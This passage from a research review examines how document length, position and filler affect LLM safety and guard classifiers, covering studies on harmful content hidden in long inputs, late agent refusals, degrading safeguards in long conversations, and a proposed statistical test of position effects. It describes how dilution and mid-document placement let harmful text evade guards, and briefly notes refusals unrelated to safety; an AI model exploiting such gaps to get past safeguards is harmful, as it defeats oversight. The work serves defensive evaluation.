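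The researchers gave each of 16 models the instruction once before the document and once after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. Three copies of GPT-4o mini with different roles judged the answers. Their verdicts matched the human labels for 92% of the answers in a test set of 500. The table shows the percentage of safe cases for six of the models.

| Model | Instruction alone | With the document |
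|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 39.6% | 12.3% |

With the document added, every model except the two Claude models scored below 55%. The drop was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-highest score among the open models on the instructions alone.

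The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the second requires two safe answers and the first only one. If a model answers safely with probability p and the document makes no difference, both answers will be safe with probability at least 2p − 1, so the scoring alone can't lower the result below that. For Llama 3.1 8B, that minimum is 48%, far above the measured 13.4%. Ten of the 16 models fell below their minimum. For the other six, including Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, the scoring could explain the whole drop if moving the instruction often changed the answer.

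Lu and colleagues don't report separate rates for the two instruction positions, though the same answers could show how often moving the instruction matters. In their two examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B complied when the instruction came before the document and answered safely when it came after. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that refusals depended on where the request stood relative to long harmless text.

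The topic of the document also mattered. For 400 of the instructions, Lu and colleagues compared the original document with random words and with a document about a different safety topic, all of the same length. The four models were least safe with the original document and about equally safe with the other two. The researchers suggest that a related document activates harmful knowledge in the model. Related text might also compete with the instruction for attention, as similar filler can in a guard model. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

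To test length, the researchers shortened 200 documents of more than 8,000 words by keeping only the paragraphs most relevant to the safety topic. The two Llama models became steadily less safe as the researchers restored more of the text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then changed little. The added paragraphs were less and less relevant, which could have improved safety and partly hidden the harm from greater length.

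### Harmful passages inside harmless tasks

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse case, a harmless request accompanied by harmful text, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had an uncensored model write 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories, combined each passage with nine ordinary tasks, and gave the resulting prompts to nine models.

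On average, the models produced harmful output for 51% of passages when asked to translate them, 40% when asked to summarise them, and 7% when asked to write posts on the same topic. The rate was highest for tasks that reproduce most of the user's text. Across all nine tasks, the rate was 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 39% for Gemini 3 Pro, 36% for GPT-5.2, 22% for GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Llama 3, so the newer models didn't consistently have lower rates.

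Chu and colleagues treat all of this output as a failure, citing a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. But a court or a content moderation team may need an accurate translation of hate speech. The rates measure how often the models continued the task, and people will disagree about how often they should have stopped.

The models could usually recognise the harm when asked to look for it. Chu and colleagues told six models to check 94 hate-speech passages for safety before translating them. Harmful output fell from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and was below 5% for the other five. The models' decisions to translate or refuse matched their safety judgements more than 93% of the time. This suggests that models given an ordinary translation request often don't treat the harm as relevant, although an instruction to check may also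 imply that the user wants a refusal.

Lu and colleagues got a similar result by telling models to put safety before helpfulness. With long documents, GPT-4o's safety rate rose from 40% to 95%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 13% to 84%. Neither team reports whether these instructions also made the models refuse harmless requests.

### Five positions in a short document

To test position, Chu and colleagues shortened the 94 hate-speech passages to about 100 tokens each. They combined each one with four harmless passages of the same length and put it in each of the five positions in turn. Every input was therefore about 500 tokens long, and the harmful passage made up about 20% of it. Six models translated the inputs, and two people labelled each translation as harmful or harmless.

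This test controls for more than the classifier tests with Wikipedia text did, because the same harmful passages appear at every position. Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful output most often when the harmful passage was somewhere in the middle. Llama 3's rate peaked at 80% with the passage in third place, and Llama 2's peaked at 51% with the passage in fourth. For Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo, the rate was lowest with the passage in last place.

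By contrast, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced less harmful output for passages in the middle than at the beginning. When the researchers read the translations, they found that these two models had skipped the passage rather than refused.

The two patterns could have the same cause. The next table uses invented rates for two models that both skip a tenth of the passages in the middle.

| Model and position | Refuses | Includes the passage if it doesn't refuse | Harmful output |
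|---|---|---|---|
| Often refuses, beginning | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Often refuses, middle | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| Never refuses, beginning | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never refuses, middle | 0% | 90% | 90% |

In the first model, weaker attention to the middle of the input prevents many refusals and a few translations, so harmful output rises. The second model never refuses, so weaker attention only prevents translations, and harmful output falls. A lower rate of harmful output for content in the middle therefore isn't evidence that a model detects harm better there.

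With 94 passages, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between neighbouring positions could be due to chance. The test covers only one category of harm, and all six models date from 2023 or 2024. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro appear in the main evaluation and in the tests of external safeguards, but not in this test, and their sensitivity to position could be quite different.

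Chu and colleagues also varied the share of harmful text in inputs of about 1,000 tokens. They put copies of one harmful passage at the beginning and filled the rest with harmless passages. Four models produced harmful output more often when the share was 10% than when it was 100%. The difference was 49 points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated nearly everything at any share.

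This looks like the dilution seen in guard models, but position may also contribute. As the share of harmful text grows, the copies extend towards the end of the input, where Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo were least likely to produce harmful output. At 100%, harmful text fills the whole input.

Refusals were also more likely when the harmful passages differed from one another. In another test, replacing five copies of one harmful passage with five different ones lowered GPT-4 Turbo's harmful output by 30 points. A test that repeats one passage may therefore underestimate how often a model would refuse a document with several kinds of harmful content.

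### Adding an external safeguard

Chu and colleagues also tested whether three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service would stop translation requests containing the 94 hate-speech passages. They then put each passage second in a series of four texts, where the other three were harmless news texts of 250 to 350 words each. In a third condition, they gave the safeguards this longer input in chunks of up to 300 words.

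The table shows how often Qwen3 still produced harmful output with each safeguard in place.

| Safeguard | Passage alone | With harmless texts | With harmless texts, in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 93.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 97.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 78.7% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

Qwen3 can translate a passage only if the safeguard lets it through, so each safeguard's miss rate is at least as high as its figure in the table. With Gemma behind the same safeguards, harmful output never exceeded 10%, because Gemma produced much less of it than Qwen3 did from the inputs the safeguards missed.

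Adding the harmless texts changed the input's length, the passage's position and its share of the input all at once, and splitting the input largely reversed all three changes, so the test can't show which one caused the misses. The test also included no wholly harmless inputs, so it can't measure false alarm rates for the chunks.

OpenAI's service did far better than the Llama Guards, but the test favours it. The researchers had used the same service to choose the harmful passages and kept only those it flagged, so its perfect result on the passages alone was almost guaranteed.

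The paper's introduction says detection dropped by at least 25 points for all four safeguards, which doesn't fit the results for OpenAI's service. With Llama Guard 2 in place, Qwen3 produced harmful translations for 97.9% of the longer inputs, so Qwen3 refused or skipped very few. OpenAI's service can't have missed more than about 7% of those inputs.

### Agents that refuse late

An AI agent uses tools over many steps, so it can refuse after it has done part of a harmful task. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested four agents on AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools for tasks such as searching the web and posting on social media. The study used versions of the tasks with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that task difficulty wouldn't limit the results. It then added up to 200,000 tokens of filler.

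The table shows how often the agents refused harmful tasks when the filler consisted of random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusals as the filler grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then rose near the 128,000-token limit |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle |

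The size of Grok 4 Fast's drop is unclear because the paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of about 10% with 200,000 tokens, while the results section gives about 40%, half the original rate.

A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent got better at recognising harm. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of its refusals. With 800,000 tokens, it refused less often than with 200,000 but performed even worse.

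Fewer refusals did not always lead to more completed harmful tasks. Grok 4 Fast's scores on harmless and harmful tasks both fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of filler, and its score on harmless tasks was zero by 200,000. With that much filler, the agent often neither refused nor did the work. With up to 50,000 tokens, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed somewhat more of the harmful tasks, probably because it refused slightly less often.

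Hadeliya and colleagues also compared random tokens with fiction, articles related to the task's category, and a list of other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano completed the largest share of the harmful work with fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and the list of other tasks. The list had the largest effect, as expected, since the agent had to work out which task to do. Grok 4 Fast's results showed no clear order.

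Placing random filler before the task instead of after it slowed the decline in harmful-task scores for both models. The researchers think this is because the instructions stay close to the point where the agent starts work. A low score can come from either a refusal or a failed attempt, so these comparisons don't show whether the type or position of the filler changed how often the agents refused.

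In an appendix, the researchers separate immediate refusals from delayed ones, where the agent used at least one tool before refusing. For example, an agent might search for material for a harmful post and refuse only when it has to publish the post. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but that share grew with the amount of filler, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

A test that records only whether the agent refused would score a delayed refusal as a success, even if the earlier steps caused harm. A delay doesn't always mean the agent missed something at the start, because a search can be harmless until the agent uses the results. But the tasks were the same at every length, so the growing proportion of delayed refusals suggests that filler made the agents slower to recognise harm in the original request.

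### Long conversations

In ordinary use, the text before a request is often a conversation that has built up over hours or days. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and warned that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, a user who first mentions suicidal intent gets a crisis hotline number, but after many messages gets an answer that goes against the safeguards.

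OpenAI didn't say how often this happened or what caused it. One possible cause is the conversation's length. Another is the model's own earlier answers, which can influence later ones much as the examples in a many-shot prompt do. The user's meaning may also emerge gradually, so that no single message looks alarming.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a new set of long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. It had also started moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding users to take breaks during long sessions. Its *Update on mental health related work* mentions further tests that simulate extended conversations.

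The next change addressed the problem, described above, of harm spread across several messages, where a request's meaning depends on something the user wrote much earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that the company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs across a conversation. A separate model also writes short "safety summaries" of earlier chats, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time if a serious risk arises.

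In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the remaining risk is unknown. If these are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%.

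## Testing whether position matters

Most of these studies changed something else along with the position of the harmful text. Even in *LongGuard*, where Chen and colleagues held length and share fixed, the passages at the start of the inputs differed from those in the middle. Chu and colleagues put the same passages in every position, but they tested whether assistants would translate them, not whether a classifier would flag them. A test for classifiers can combine the two approaches with several versions of each input that differ only in where the harmful passage is.

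### Building the inputs

The test has five steps.

1. Choose harmful passages that the classifier labels unsafe on their own.
2. Choose a total length and some filler for each passage, and use the same filler in every version.
3. Put the passage after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the filler.
4. Put harmless passages of similar length in the same five places.
5. Record "unsafe", "safe" and invalid outputs separately.

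For example, a 100-word passage with 1,900 words of filler would start at word 1, 476, 951, 1,426 or 1,901. It would make up 5% of the input each time, and the filler would stay in the same order. This test can't use copies of the passage as filler, as the test of length did, because they would put harmful text at every position.

If the classifier misses a harmful passage presented alone, it will probably miss that passage anywhere in a longer input, so testing the passage doesn't help measure the effect of position. But leaving such passages out raises recall, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the classifier misses harmful content in general.

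The harmless passages show whether a position makes the classifier better at detecting harm or just more likely to answer "unsafe". Some assistants trained to resist hidden instructions ignored a harmless question because it came second, and a classifier might likewise flag anything near the end. The harmless passages should be ones the classifier sometimes gets wrong, such as questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Chen and colleagues also tested harmless passages, but they reported only unsafe recall by position.

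### Comparing two positions

Suppose a researcher tests 200 harmful passages at the start and in the middle of the same filler.

| | Caught in the middle | Missed in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Caught at the start | 150 | 30 |
| Missed at the start | 10 | 10 |

Unsafe recall is 90% at the start (180 of 200) and 80% in the middle (160 of 200). The 160 passages with the same result in both positions don't help decide which position is better. If position made no difference, the other 40 would split about evenly between "only at the start" and "only in the middle". McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

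(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

A value this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.002. An exact calculation, which treats the 40 passages like coin tosses, gives nearly the same result.

Recall differs by 10 points between the two positions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this difference. If the researcher had tested 200 passages at the start and 200 others in the middle, the same two recall figures would have given a p-value of about 0.005. Testing the same passages in both positions helps more when fewer of them change label.

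Smaller differences take many more passages to detect. If 20% of passages change label between the two positions, a researcher needs about 155 passages for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in recall, and about 625 for a 5-point difference. Testing five positions also gives ten pairs to compare, so one may look significant by chance. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the main comparison in advance or require a p-value below 0.005, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the ten pairs.

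How invalid outputs are counted can change the conclusion. Suppose that 12 of the 30 passages caught only at the start produced neither label in the middle. An application that blocks invalid outputs would stop those 12, raising recall in the middle to 86%. That leaves 18 passages stopped only at the start and 10 stopped only in the middle, and the p-value rises to 0.13. In practice, 36% of NemotronGuard V3's outputs at 32,768 words contained neither label.

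### Copies of one passage

A researcher with only 20 harmful passages could put each one in ten different fillers to get 200 inputs per position. Suppose that in all ten fillers, the classifier catches three of the passages only at the start and one only in the middle. The counts are again 30 and 10, and McNemar's test again gives a p-value of 0.002. But only four passages behaved differently in the two positions, and 63% of the time, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three to one.

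The test assumes that the results are independent, but results from copies of the same passage aren't. If the classifier recognises a request from one distinctive word, it will probably recognise it in all ten fillers. The researcher can average the results for each passage and compare the 20 averages. Extra fillers still show whether the result depends on a particular filler, but they don't replace additional passages.

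Published tests often have fewer independent passages than inputs. Chu and colleagues took their 94 hate-speech passages from a set built by asking a model 50 questions per category and collecting five answers to each, so some of the 94 are probably different answers to the same question. When they tested external safeguards, they also put the same three harmless texts around every passage, so the results could depend on those texts.

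In *LongGuard*, the 960 prompts with harmful requests at the front, middle or end of harmless text use only 80 different requests. These prompts might suit a matched test of position, but Chen and colleagues report only overall recall on them. For the Wikipedia inputs, they calculated confidence intervals by resampling individual inputs, although each passage appears in two inputs with different filler. Resampling passages would probably give wider intervals.

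### Length limits, thresholds and instructions

The researcher needs to count tokens with each classifier's own tokenizer, include the template and the answer in the count, and check that the software hasn't dropped any text. *AprielGuard* left Llama Guard 2 out of a test with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens because its window holds only about 8,000. The paper included ShieldGemma, which has a window of about the same size and caught 3% of the unsafe inputs. The length limit may have caused some of the misses.

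Software settings can also change the limit. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues used YaRN, which adapts a model's position encodings to longer inputs, with the Qwen models on which PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard are built. YaRN extends these models' standard context window fourfold. If the two guards also used YaRN in the main test, the context window can't explain why they did worse on the longest inputs.

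False alarm rates can also change with input length, even at a fixed threshold. *AprielGuard* ran Prompt Guard 2 on overlapping chunks of long inputs and used the highest chunk score. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged 17% of harmless inputs in public attack-detection tests, most of them short, and 71% in a test with longer inputs. The longer inputs were simulated agent workflows, so their content may account for part of the increase.

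One solution is to set the threshold so that the classifier flags the same percentage of harmless inputs at every length. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule to compare classifiers. With default settings, the paper's own classifier and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had almost the same F1 on user requests, 88.8% and 88.5%. When each could flag at most 5% of safe requests, the paper's classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6%. Models that write out a verdict tend to give it a probability near 0 or 1, so raising their threshold discards many correct detections.

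Comparing positions requires the rate of false alarms at each position as well as the rate of catches. Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful passages and flags 10% of harmless ones at the start of an input, but catches 80% and flags 3% in the middle. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the curves for harmful and harmless passages are 2.6 standard deviations apart at the start and 2.7 in the middle. The guard therefore distinguishes the two kinds of passage about equally well in both places, but gives everything in the middle a lower score. An operator can set a separate threshold for long inputs, but not for passages in the middle, because the operator doesn't know where the harmful passage is. The extra misses are therefore still a problem, even if the guard distinguishes harmful passages just as well in the middle.

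The distance between the passage and the guard's instructions may also be a cause. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis with NVIDIA, gives the prompts for a range of guards. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard receives its policy before the user's text, while Granite Guardian 4.1 receives its criteria afterwards. NemotronGuard V3 receives the list of categories before the text and the request for a verdict after it. *AprielGuard* also puts its instructions after the text.

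A passage at the start of the text is close to the instructions in some guards and far from them in others. For guards that accept a custom policy, the researcher can test every position twice, first with the policy before the text and then with it after. If the position where detection is weakest moves from the end to the start, distance from the instructions is the likely cause. If it doesn't move, the cause is probably something else. Moving the policy may also make the guard less accurate overall, because it was trained on a particular layout, so the researcher should compare positions within each layout.

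### Human and automatic labels

A classifier test with known passages doesn't need a judge, because the correct label is the same at every position. But a test that measures an assistant's output needs a judge to decide whether the output is harmful. Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service in their main evaluation. On 600 answers, the service and the two newer Llama Guards each matched the human labels about 80% of the time.

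For the tests of length, share, position and variety, the researchers switched to two human annotators. A translation usually keeps the order of the original, so a harmful passage in the middle of the input ends up in the middle of the output. An automatic judge that tends to miss harm in the middle would label some of these translations harmless, which would make the assistant look safer than it is on those inputs.

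The same problem can affect classifier tests if an automatic judge labels whole documents. Suppose 100 documents contain harm in the middle, and the judge misses 30 of them. The classifier misses the same 30 and 10 others, so its true recall is 60%. Measured against the judge's labels, its recall is 60 of 70, or 86%.

Using several judges can help only if they don't share the same weakness. Ovalle and colleagues used a group of language models to label much of their training data. The group agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. These averages don't show whether agreement was lower when the harm was in a particular place. For a position test, annotators would ideally label each harmful passage before anyone adds filler, and label outputs without knowing where the passage was.

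### Choosing the filler

Chen and colleagues used a matched design to compare types of filler. They put each passage in two inputs, one with random Wikipedia text and the other with Wikipedia text on a similar topic, keeping the length and position the same. Mean unsafe recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher with the related text, depending on length. The effect was two to three times as large for responses as for prompts, and only GPT-OSS-SafeGuard did better with random text.

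They suggest that related text keeps the subject of the risk active in the model, which makes the harmful passage easier to recognise. But related text might also raise the scores of harmless passages, and this can't be ruled out because the paper reports only unsafe recall for this comparison. The direction of the effect is surprising, since similar text can also compete with the harmful passage for attention, and related documents made assistants less safe in Lu and colleagues' tests.

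Other kinds of filler text made a larger difference. The table shows the mean unsafe recall of six guards, without splitting, in Chen and colleagues' smaller test of these fillers.

| Filler | 256 words | 2,048 | 32,768 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 69% | 44% | 27% | −41 points |
| Program code | 84% | 66% | 49% | −35 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 72% | 51% | 39% | −33 |

Recall also falls with length in text other than English encyclopedia articles. It was at least 15 points higher in code than in conversations at every length reported, though each figure comes from only about 50 harmful passages. A harmful question may be easier to notice among lines of code than among other questions, but the researchers didn't test this.

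A position test should therefore use filler that resembles the text the classifier will see in practice, and preferably more than one kind. It's unclear whether the type of filler also changes where in the input the classifier performs worst, because Chen and colleagues averaged their position results over random and related filler.

### Benchmarks with short texts

Standard benchmarks can't show much about position because their texts are too short. The table gives the average text lengths, in words, that Chen and colleagues measured.

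| Benchmark | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 75 | 272 |
| ToxicChat | 28 | not tested |
| XSTest | 8 | 139 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 111 | not tested |
| Aegis 2.0 | 45 | 116 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 11 | not tested |
| HarmBench | 65 | 218 |

The main score in Artificial Analysis' comparison is the average F1 on the first three benchmarks. The company ran each guard on 7,232 prompts and left the response field empty. The average prompt length, weighted by the number of prompts from each benchmark, is about 38 words. A harmful request usually takes up much of a prompt that short, so its position can't vary much.

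*GLiGuard* (2026) compares a new guard with WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, among others, on five sets of prompts and four sets of responses. Chen and colleagues also measured the length of the texts in all nine sets, and the longest average is 218 words, for HarmBench responses. A ranking based on such short texts does not show that PolyGuard still catches half of the harmful passages at 32,768 words, while WildGuard catches almost none.

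Higher scores on these benchmarks won't show whether the position of harmful content matters. After removing items whose labels conflicted with their own policy, Ovalle and colleagues found that many models already exceed 95% F1 on several public datasets. Artificial Analysis's list of what future guard benchmarks should cover includes multi-turn conversations, tool calls and images, but not input length or the position of harmful content.

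### Natural conversations and documents

Inserting a passage gives the researcher control, but the resulting document isn't natural. The subject changes abruptly at both ends of the passage, which could make the passage easier to notice. Ghorbanpour and Fraser built their lists from unrelated sentences because no existing collection of long texts let them vary length, the share of harmful content and its position independently. They acknowledge that using unrelated sentences may make the task easier, since the model doesn't have to follow a narrative. Chen and colleagues call for tests on naturally occurring long text.

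Inserted passages tend to be recognisable as harmful on their own, especially if the researcher selects them for that reason. Ghorbanpour and Fraser found that Llama 3 detected explicit harm better than implicit harm, such as an insult that depends on a stereotype. Position could have a larger effect on the detection of implicit harm, because detecting it may require more of the surrounding text.

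Some harm is spread across an input rather than found in one position, so tests that move a single passage through a document can't reproduce it. *AgentHazard* (2026) describes harmful tasks for AI agents, divided into steps that each look harmless. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of these tasks when given only the first step, 12% when given the first two, 22% when given the first three and 27% when given all the steps. Unlike in the Wikipedia tests, detection improved as the input grew, because each step added evidence instead of filler.

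*AprielGuard* used long inputs that were closer to natural text. It added harmful content to harmless documents in ways that kept the text coherent, for example in a case description, a metadata field or a comment thread. It didn't report results by position.

Even those results might not have shown whether position matters. The guard missed only about six unsafe inputs, too few to compare the beginning, middle and end. When it reasoned first, it missed about 30, which might be enough to reveal a large difference. Each document also had its own harmful content, so the comparison wouldn't separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

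Good results on short texts may not carry over to longer and more varied ones. Qwen3Guard in strict mode caught 94% of harmful inputs in the public benchmarks but 25% in the team's agent workflows, which are up to 32,000 tokens long. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell from 86% to 46%. The workflows also contain tool calls and records of an agent's reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

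Fan fiction is a source of long texts that people wrote for their own purposes. Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023), in *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, collected a million works with up to 36 types of content warning. The fan fiction writers assigned the warnings to whole works, so the warnings don't show where the distressing content is. A warning for violence also doesn't mean that a story breaks an AI company's rules.

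In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) tried to locate the passages in a document that call for a trigger warning. Three people judged whether each of 4,135 five-sentence passages needed a specific warning, drawn from a set of eight. At least one person thought the warning was needed for 46% of the passages, but at least two thought so for only 23%. Agreement was low for most of the warnings, even though the annotators met weekly to discuss unclear cases, so the position of harm in a natural document depends partly on who reads it.

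The way the researchers selected passages would also bias a test of position. Distressing content was rare in these works, so they searched for keywords and took the first matching sentence in each document, with two sentences on either side. This favours explicit content and early positions. A test based on these passages would include few cases from late in a story, and only from stories where no keyword had appeared earlier.

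Researchers still don't seem to have tested classifiers by moving harmful content through natural long text while keeping everything else the same. Email threads and forum discussions might make such a test possible. If a harmful message doesn't reply to anything and nobody replies to it, researchers could move it elsewhere in the thread without making the conversation incoherent. They could also replace it with a harmless message by the same person to measure false alarms. This method wouldn't work for a story or a legal argument, where moving a passage can change its meaning.
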